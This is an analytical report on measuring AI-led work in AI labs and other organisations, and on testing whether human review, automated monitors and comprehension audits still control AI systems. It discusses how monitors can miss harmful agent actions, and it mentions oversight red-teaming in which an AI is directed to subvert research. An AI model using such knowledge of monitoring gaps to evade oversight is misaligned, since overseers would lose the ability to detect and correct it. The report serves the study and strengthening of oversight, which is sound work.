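The extra analyses could still change what the team believes and which projects it pursues, so the AI may have gained influence without displacing anyone. The team therefore needs both figures. A fixed list, by contrast, becomes outdated as people take on new tasks, such as reading agents' logs. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may also stop reporting gains on an automated task because they no longer consider it part of their job.

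### Staff surveys and METR's reviews

Companies often ask their staff how much AI changes the pace of work, which the share of work that AI leads does not measure. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, for each kind of task, how many hours AI saves per week, how much faster the work goes, and how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. They rate such surveys as highly feasible but warn that the answers are subjective. People can overestimate the benefit when AI tools are new to them, and may underestimate it once they are used to the tools.

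Anthropic used a survey of this kind in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' risk assessments, reviewed the report's section on automated R&D and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar questions. METR then revised its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The revised version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, keeps the objections to the survey and applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

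METR's other criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The same criticism applies to the index, because a company with no work at AL5 could still be developing new models much faster than before.

METR later found signs of this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Thezvi quotes the report's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that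 METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting researchers, and that little of the speedup came from fully autonomous work. That fits an index with most work at AL3 and none at AL5. But METR estimated the pace of progress, so its result does not confirm that Claude led 26% of the work.

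Individual Anthropic staff reported far larger gains than METR estimated for the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae instead gives 12 as the upper end of the answers. It adds that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company. METR's separate survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported change in the value of work of between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR also doubts the size of that effect.

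Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

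KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Without METR's access to that material, readers would have had only the company's account.

### Staff time, spending and customers' use

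Several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose don't require anyone to judge who led a task. For one of them, a company would use software to record how researchers divide their time, then report the average and median share spent on each activity. If researchers spend less time writing code or designing experiments and more time directing AI systems and reviewing their output, AI is probably doing more of the work. However, these shares can also change because the company's priorities have changed. The software also could not record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, and the company would have to address employees' privacy.

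Another metric is the capital share of R&D spending, which Chan and colleagues define as spending on computing power divided by total AI R&D spending. A rising share could mean that computers are replacing researchers' labour, or that the company is training a larger model. Suppose a company spends £80 million on computing and £20 million on other AI R&D, a capital share of 80%. Doubling the computing budget to train a larger model would raise the share to 89%, even if AI did no more of the research.

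The distribution of computing power is a more specific sign. If a growing share goes to running AI models for the company's own staff and agents, AI is probably doing more work. The number of researchers is a weaker sign. Automation could reduce it, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes people more productive while the work still needs them. A company could therefore hire more researchers as it automates more.

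Outsiders can estimate a few of these metrics, such as headcount, from public sources. But *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that evidence about automated AI R&D comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". It says the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI R&D. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically, developing new ones, and designing transparency rules that give outsiders better access.

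Some proposed disclosures would not measure how much of the work AI leads. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). This would help outsiders follow how quickly models are improving. But a company could report steady progress in perplexity whether it gave AI much more of its research to lead or none.

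Anthropic's Economic Index classifies uses of Claude as automation, in which the user largely hands over a task, or augmentation, in which the user works on it with Claude. ETCentric's *Anthropic Launches Economic Index to Track the AI Economy* (2025) reports the first results, which classified 57% of use on the Claude.ai website as augmentation and 43% as automation. In a later 2025 edition, Anthropic found automation in about half of the uses on the website and in 77% of business uses through its API, which lets other companies' software call Claude.

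The gap between 50% and 77% shows how strongly the channel affects the result. Software that calls Claude thousands of times a day has few opportunities for conversation, so more automation is to be expected there. A person may still check every output later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see. The shares also count only uses of one supplier's product, not the work that customers do without it. If a firm moved its routine tasks from the website to the API, its measured automation might rise even though its staff decided as much as before.

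In a January 2026 edition, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude could perform, now weighting each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. This changed which jobs appeared most exposed. Claude did well on large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Its success rate fell as tasks became longer, so counting only whether people try Claude for a task would overstate how much of the job it can do.

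### Code and judgement

The most widely quoted figure of this kind is the share of code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported Anthropic's figure for 2026, which is about three times the share of R&D work that the company says Claude led in August. The two figures cover different work, but a gap of this size is unsurprising. An engineer may specify a program in detail, reject two versions and accept the third. Claude has then written all the code, but the engineer made the important choices. The code share also doesn't count the researcher's decision that the program was worth writing.

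The Next Web also reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much a process can gain when only one part of it speeds up. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, projects still take half as long as before, so output can at most double. In general, if the other work takes a fraction n of the time, output can rise to at most 1/n times its original level.

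The same limit appears in an online discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, giving his personal view of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If code output more than doubles under these assumptions, something else must have changed. AI may have sped up the other work too, or staff may be writing code they would not have bothered with before. One participant described testing more product ideas than before and finding that about the same share of them were good. More code can therefore mean more useful work, but the volume of code alone does not measure how much more.

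To find out about judgement, an organisation has to ask about particular decisions. Chan and colleagues propose a survey for high-stakes ones, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. For each decision, staff would state whether AI:

- generated the options that people chose from
- provided analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the documents
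- made recommendations that people adopted without significant change
- raised a risk that changed the decision

They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe the oversight. A company could add these questions to the form that managers already complete to approve a training run. Ten such approvals a year would hardly affect the share of work at AL4, even if AI effectively settled all ten. The answers are subjective, though, and staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues also consider the results highly sensitive because they could reveal a company's strategy.

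### Whether people gain or lose control

These shares don't distinguish AI use that gives people more control from AI use that takes it away. One researcher might hand all her coding to Claude and use the time to test five of her own ideas instead of one. Another might approve experiments that Claude proposed because he no longer understands the project well enough to object. Both could be working at AL4. Kulveit and colleagues left open the distinction between these two kinds of use, and Davidson's defence of delegation depends on it.

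Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the results they want. An organisation could start by checking a sample of AI-led tasks for this understanding and control.

Measurement could begin with interviews. The interviewer would choose a recent task and ask a staff member who picked the problem, which alternatives they considered, and what result would have made them stop. METR interviewed about 15 key staff at Anthropic, so such interviews are practical even in a secretive company. The answers would share some of the weaknesses of the productivity surveys, because people may believe they steered a project more than they did.

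A prediction test relies less on self-reports. At the insurer, the claims manager could write down how she expects the AI to treat twenty invented claims, then run them through the system. If her predictions get worse over the year while the AI settles more claims, she is losing her understanding of the system. The claims should include unusual ones, since anybody could predict the routine cases. In research, the test should cover the system's aims, methods and limits rather than its findings, because an unexpected discovery may be what the researcher wanted.

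A control test would check whether the manager can still change what the AI does. For example, she might tell it in the usual way to require stronger evidence for storm damage, then check whether its decisions on the next test claims match what she intended. She would also check that its handling of other kinds of claim had not changed by accident. A rising share of AI-led work may be extending her control if she can predict the system's behaviour and redirect it reliably, but it is a reason for concern if she can do neither, even when the individual payments are correct.

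## Testing whether human review still changes decisions

A claims manager who can predict and redirect the AI controls its general behaviour, but individual claims depend on the handlers who sign its recommendations. A signature does not show how carefully the handler considered the recommendation. In January the insurer's handlers changed 720 of the 6,000 recommendations they reviewed (12%), and in December they changed 120 of 4,000 (3%). To judge whether review still works, the insurer needs to know how many wrong recommendations the handlers signed.

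### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Ignoring cases in which a reviewer overturns a correct recommendation, the override rate is the product of two quantities:

override rate = error rate × catch rate

The error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those errors that reviewers notice and change. Suppose that in January the AI was wrong in 16% of reviewed claims and handlers caught 75% of its errors. This gives the observed override rate of 12%. The 3% override rate in December could mean that the AI made fewer errors or that handlers missed a larger share of them.

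| | Error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Errors caught | Errors signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16% | 75% | 12% | 720 | 240 |
| December, better recommendations | 4% | 75% | 3% | 120 | 40 |
| December, inattentive reviewers | 16% | 18.75% | 3% | 120 | 520 |

The insurer introduced no new model that year, but the error rate could still have fallen if the claims became simpler or someone corrected the data the AI uses. A mixture of the two explanations would also fit the monthly figures, which are consistent with both 40 bad decisions and 520.

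Mistaken overrides make the override rate even harder to interpret. A handler who rejected 3% of recommendations at random would have the same rate as a careful one. If 160 of the 4,000 recommendations were wrong, she would reject about five of them, along with about 115 correct ones. A minimum override rate is therefore a poor target, because staff could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

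The insurer also has to decide what counts as an override. If its software counts every edit, a £5 correction to a £2,000 payment counts as much as a refusal to pay. A supervisor may restore the AI's answer after a handler has changed it. The insurer should record the size of each change and whether it remained in the final decision.

### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The organisation mixes recommendations it knows are wrong in with the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

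Suppose the insurer inserts 200 wrong recommendations. Handlers should find about 150 if they catch 75% of errors, and about 38 if they catch 18.75%. Chance would rarely move either count by more than about twelve, so the insurer could easily tell which explanation was closer to the truth. Twenty inserted errors would probably be enough to distinguish these two cases, but too few to detect a decline from 75% to 60%.

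The insurer can then estimate the AI's error rate by dividing the override rate by the catch rate. If the override rate is 3%, a catch rate of 75% implies that 4% of recommendations are wrong, while a catch rate of 19% implies that about 16% are. This works only if reviewers rarely override correct recommendations. To check, the insurer can include some recommendations that experienced handlers have already confirmed as correct and count how many the reviewers overturn.

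The inserted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes. Almost any handler would notice a payment for a car the customer never owned, but few might notice that the AI had applied last year's policy terms. Complaints and past audits are good sources of realistic errors. The insurer could insert these errors into copies of closed claims and block any resulting payments, so that the test does not affect customers. The test should include wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, since handlers may be much better at spotting one than the other.

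Adding test errors too quickly could also distort the results. If the AI makes 160 errors a month, adding 200 in one month would more than double the number that handlers encounter. They might become more alert and score better than they would in normal work. Spreading the test over six months would reduce this problem. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which claims are part of a test.

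Even a well-designed test includes only errors that somebody at the insurer can recognise. If a new kind of fraud deceives both the AI and the experienced handlers, nobody will know to include an example of it in the test.

### Time, workload and reasons

Evidence from review logs is easier to collect, so the insurer can check it every month. The most obvious measure is the time per decision, but an average can mislead. The insurer's handlers spend an average of six minutes on each sign-off, or 400 hours on December's 4,000. They would have the same average if they approved 3,600 claims in ten seconds each and spent almost an hour on each of the others. The insurer should look at how the times vary and compare them with the time a careful person needs just to read the documents. Handlers may still be right to approve a simple claim quickly, and some of the longer times may include breaks.

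The number of reviews per person shows whether careful review is possible. If ten handlers share 4,000 reviews over 20 working days, each has 20 a day. With only two handlers, each has 100 a day, which would take ten hours at six minutes per review.

Written reasons are useful if reviewers give them for approvals as well as overrides and refer to facts in the file. The same sentence on hundreds of claims suggests that reviewers are not considering each one. If the AI drafts the reasons, they are weak evidence of human thought.

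Review time attracted public attention in 2023 because of PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. It compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and sent mismatches to company doctors to deny. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

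Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple matching software with no AI, that it sped up payment for common procedures, and that it ran after patients had received treatment, so it did not deny them care. Even if all of this is true, nobody can assess a medical case in 1.2 seconds. The list of accepted treatments determined the outcome of these claims, so how carefully the list was made matters more than the doctors' signatures.

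UnitedHealth faced similar accusations over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimated how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, Ross and Herman reported in STAT, a health news site, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. A low override rate under such a target would not show that staff agreed with the algorithm, since they had little freedom to depart from it. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide for planning care and did not make coverage decisions, which it said were based on Medicare's criteria.

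Patients and their families sued both companies in 2023. The complaint against UnitedHealth put nH Predict's error rate at 90%, because about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be taken as the error rate for all denials. The low number of appeals doesn't show that the other denials were correct either.

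In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The following month a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case against Cigna and let part continue. At this stage of a US lawsuit, judges generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so neither ruling decided whether human review had been nominal.

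### Recording a judgement before the advice

The insurer can test whether a handler who agrees with the AI reached the answer herself by hiding the recommendation until she has written down her own decision, then showing it to her and letting her change her mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which used this kind of procedure.

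Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ten of the 22 studies judged these only from the advice and the final decision. Under that approach, a handler who ignores the AI but happens to have the right answer already gets credit for relying on it appropriately. Another ten studies used measures that focus on cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. The following invented results are for a handler with 100 such cases:

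| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 54 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of her own errors that she corrects after seeing good advice, which is 90% (54 out of 60). Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct answers that she keeps after seeing bad advice, which is 25% (10 out of 40). She usually accepts good advice, but she also accepts most bad advice. Her switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer, is 84%. It counts good and bad switches together, so it cannot be used on its own to identify this weakness.

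She ends with 64 correct answers. She would have had 40 if she had kept all her first answers, and 60 if she had always followed the AI. With the advice, she gets 24 more right than she would have alone, but only four more than the AI would have. An insurer could reasonably ask whether those four justify the cost of her review, or whether she should review different claims.

The remaining two studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, a way of judging whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. This view also covers cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer.

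The insurer could use the procedure on a random sample of 200 claims. At 30 minutes per unaided decision, the sample would take 100 hours, compared with 20 hours for ordinary sign-offs. It would show how often handlers would have reached a different outcome without the AI, but not whether they think independently when they see the recommendation from the start. To test that, the insurer would need to compare final override rates. If handlers reject 10% of recommendations in the sample but 3% of similar ones in their normal work, seeing the AI's answer first probably discourages them from forming their own.

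Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for testing whether review changes decisions. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express great trust in a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they don't trust because they have to. They also found that attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, helped in some experiments. Explanations based on examples showed no effect, and explanations can even increase over-reliance, so adding a paragraph of reasoning to each recommendation may not make reviewers more careful.

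The evidence on accumulated influence has a serious gap. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure single interactions, while few follow how reliance changes as people gain experience or the system changes. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. Tasks included classifying birds and judging hotel reviews. These experiments can show that people miss errors, but not how quickly a claims department's catch rate falls over a year. They also rarely measured the loss of skill that could weaken review over time. An insurer would have to repeat its own tests to measure these changes.

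Most of these measures also need a correct answer to compare with. Finding one is manageable for a claim that the insurer should either pay or refuse, but much harder for a report written by generative AI, parts of which may be useful, misleading or a matter of taste.

### The SCHUFA ruling

European law also has to deal with decisions that a person formally makes but a machine largely determines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Organisations could easily avoid the rule if a person's signature were enough to make a decision count as human.

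SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

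The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank usually cannot explain how the agency calculated a score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it if its work counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. Under the ruling, the agency can fall within Article 22 even though another company makes the final decision.

The ruling set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. This pattern is strong evidence, but it is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. Loan officers might follow 98% of low scores because they never look at anything else, or because they examine every file and find the scores nearly always right.

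A bank could get direct evidence of how strongly it relies on the score by changing the score on copies of past applications and leaving everything else the same. Suppose its loan officers approve 100 test applications with good scores, and a comparable group refuses 90 of the same applications when the scores are bad. The score then largely determines the outcome, however long the officers spend on each file. The Court did not prescribe this test.

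### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

When agents carry out long tasks, it is impractical for a person to approve every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* shows how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, supervise it instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. The study also measured how often users interrupted the agent during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

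At least some experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. An organisation that counts approvals should also count interventions.

The size of the effect is open to interpretation. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption, and The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, or have longer turns, which give them more time to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may already have been different from those who gave up after ten. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have learned how to change the setting.

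People interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. To measure what share of agents' errors their supervisors catch, an organisation would still need to insert known errors into the agents' work.

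The agent also involves people by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. An organisation should count these stops separately from user interruptions, because a new model that asked fewer questions could reduce human involvement without users deciding to be less involved.

The pattern was less reassuring in software that calls Claude directly, where some form of human involvement was present in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

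Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would slow users down without necessarily making the agent safer. The company sells the agent and has an interest in lighter rules, but the PxDx case supports its point that requiring human approval can achieve little. Its evidence that people can supervise an agent by interrupting it comes mainly from programming, where they can run the code and see whether it works, but nothing automatically flags a wrongly refused insurance claim.

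### Automated monitoring and the cases that reach people

At a large AI company, agents may take so many actions that software has to do most of the checking. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000.

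A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. According to Mint, these go to further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

The 100% coverage figure means that the monitor checks every action on the platform, but it could still miss harmful ones. Its block rate is ambiguous, like the insurer's override rate, because a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is ineffective. Seeded errors would help here too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes oversight red-teaming, an earlier proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company directs an AI system to subvert research and checks whether its normal oversight detects this.

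The 50 weekly cases could be enough if the automated review reliably ranks the most serious ones highest. People could check the ranking by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the system did not escalate, including some it never flagged. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic also proposes measuring how long review takes. This matters because a review the next day can only discover harm that blocking the action could have prevented.

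### Comprehension audits

People can only judge work they understand. Anthropic's automation index rates how much work Claude leads, but a person can supervise and approve that work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, in which AI researchers must explain AI-produced work to independent auditors.

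The auditors choose a "contribution", which might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all of it, even if hundreds of agent runs produced it. The auditors study the code, results and decision records, then call the team to a meeting at short notice.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. Staff may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after the work was finished, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.

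The auditors grade five areas and expect different levels of understanding:

- Deep understanding of the architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to the result.
- Good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results.

At least one member of the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no one has to know everything. Staff do not have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or gaps caused by a colleague's recent departure. One critical gap causes a failure, which would pause releases that depend on the work. A scientific mistake does not count as a failure if the team understands what it did.

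Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A modest number of audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a problem confined to a few projects. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing work that shows signs of weak review, but they also need random audits to track how the failure rate changes over time.

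Bodkin and colleagues looked for such signs in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In mid-2026, human reviewers formally reviewed about 80% of code changes without detectable AI use, much the same as in early 2024, but their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For changes with traceable AI use, comments were at 36% of that rate. An organisation that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed most of this change.

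The fall could have causes other than reviewers becoming careless. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments per line would have dropped to about 35% of the old rate. Much of the fall could therefore come from people spreading a similar amount of effort over more code, though this comparison is rough because the groups are not identical. AI-written code may also contain fewer of the small faults that reviewers used to comment on.

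A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, gives some reason to expect audits to change behaviour. People who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to accept a machine's answer uncritically. Staff who might have to explain their work could take more care to understand it, but they might also spend more time preparing for questions than finding faults.

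Cramming is an obvious way to cheat. Auditors can limit it by giving short notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions or looking for evidence in old decision records. An outside audit firm may also be lenient because it depends on the company for fees or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour independent accreditation and, eventually, legally required audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

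Another objection is that companies could blame researchers for failing to follow more work than anyone could read. The proposal makes understanding a collective responsibility and forbids companies from punishing individuals for a failed audit. Researchers would still know that a failed audit could delay a release, and the ban on punishment may not remove that pressure.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that somebody must understand the important parts, though people need not read every line. Some researchers would dispute the need for any human understanding, because AI reviewers might eventually be more reliable. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown automated review to be adequate for this purpose.

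No company has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding onboarding and system access. The auditors would grade separately at first, aiming for at least 90% agreement. Agreement would show that they apply the standard consistently, but they could agree on a standard that is too easy. If every team passed, the pilot would not show whether the teams had a good understanding or the test was ineffective.

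A company could check whether its audit questions are hard enough by asking researchers from another team to study a contribution for one evening and then take a mock audit. If they passed, the questions would be too easy to show that the original team understood its work. The company should also insert errors into AI-produced changes and see whether the team catches them, since a researcher may explain a system well and still approve a faulty change to it.

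## Measuring power over group decisions and over the options people see

Seeded errors and comprehension audits test whether people notice faults in an AI system's work. In a group decision, the outcome also depends on the rule that combines the members' views. If a bank gives an AI system a vote on its credit committee, the human members may lose influence over which loans the bank makes, even if they are as careful as before. Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers some ways to measure that loss.

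### Decisive coalitions on a credit committee

A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree. It is minimal if it needs every one of its members to do so. Suppose three people, A, B and C, decide on loans by majority vote. Any two of them can settle the outcome, so the minimal coalitions are AB, AC and BC. All three are also a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because if one left, the other two could still settle the outcome.

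Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use coalitions of this kind to model how people lose collective control over decisions. They work at RAND, a US research organisation, and propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups have the power to settle decisions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems

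They also describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human control. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If a committee shrinks from five people to three, two people can settle a loan where it used to take three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. If an AI replaces C, the minimal coalitions become AB, A with the AI, and B with the AI. Each still has two members, but the AI belongs to two of the three coalitions, and either person can now approve a loan with only the AI's support. In AI agenda control, the AI shapes which options reach the people who decide, and this can leave the committee's voting rule unchanged.

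If the bank then lets the AI's recommendation take effect automatically, A and B can no longer decide anything, and the AI on its own is the only minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux's model has the same kind of end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

An organisation with a decision register could calculate the three metrics from it. At the invented insurer in January, a handler had to approve each payment of up to £500 and a supervisor could veto it, so making a payment took a coalition of two people. By December the AI was the only minimal coalition for the 5,000 claims it settled without review. It belonged to no minimal coalition for the 4,000 claims handlers signed, even though they changed only 3% of its recommendations. Coalitions identified from the rules therefore show formal authority but not real authority.

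Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in fields such as military operations and critical infrastructure. The model is theoretical, and apparently no one has published a trial of the metrics in a real organisation. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. All of these are easier to observe than coalitions, and the first two can reveal that people have lost real authority when counting coalitions would not.

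### Defaults and voting power

Suppose the bank replaces its majority vote with a rule that the AI's recommendation stands unless both A and B object. If everyone states a view, this rule always gives the same result as a majority vote of A, B and the AI, so the decisive coalitions are the same and each still includes a person. The results can differ only when someone doesn't state a view.

Suppose the AI recommends 100 bad loans. A and B each examine half of them, chosen independently, object to every bad loan they examine, and ignore the rest. On average, 25 loans get two objections, and under the default rule the bank makes the other 75. Under a majority vote, those 75 would wait, because each would need a second vote in favour besides the AI's and neither A nor B would give one. The default rule does better when the AI is right. If all 100 loans were good, a majority vote would delay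 the 25, on average, that neither A nor B examined, while the default rule would release the money at once.

Voting-power indices have the same weakness as the coalition count. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose when that member changed their vote. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power as their share of all critical positions across every winning coalition. The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one, across every possible order in which members could join one at a time.

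| Rule | Minimal coalitions for approving a loan | AI's Banzhaf power | AI's Shapley-Shubik power | Can the bank lend if no person acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of A, B and the AI | AB, A+AI, B+AI | 33% | 33% | No |
| AI's recommendation stands unless A and B both object | AB, A+AI, B+AI | 33% | 33% | Yes |
| The AI and at least one person must approve | A+AI, B+AI | 60% | 67% | No |
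| AI's recommendation takes effect automatically | AI | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices give different results when a decision needs approval from the AI and at least one of two people, A and B. The winning coalitions are A with the AI, B with the AI, and all three together. The AI is critical in all three and each person is critical in one, so the Banzhaf index gives the AI three of the five critical positions. In the Shapley-Shubik index, the AI is the deciding member in four of the six possible orders of joining. The Banzhaf index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index assumes that every order of joining is. Neither assumption describes a real committee, so an organisation that uses an index should choose one and use it every year.

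Both indices depend only on which coalitions win, so they can't distinguish the default rule from the majority vote, but another part of social choice theory can. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one result, and proposes judging such rules by axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should satisfy. One well-known axiom, anonymity, requires that the outcome not change if two members swap ballots. Under the default rule, if the AI votes yes while A and B are silent, the bank lends. If the AI and A swap ballots, there is no AI recommendation to stand, so the bank does not lend. The default rule therefore violates anonymity once members can stay silent, whereas a majority vote does not.

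This check is useful when designing a rule. For monitoring, the bank could record what happens if nobody acts and count the loans it approves that way.

### Several AI votes from one model

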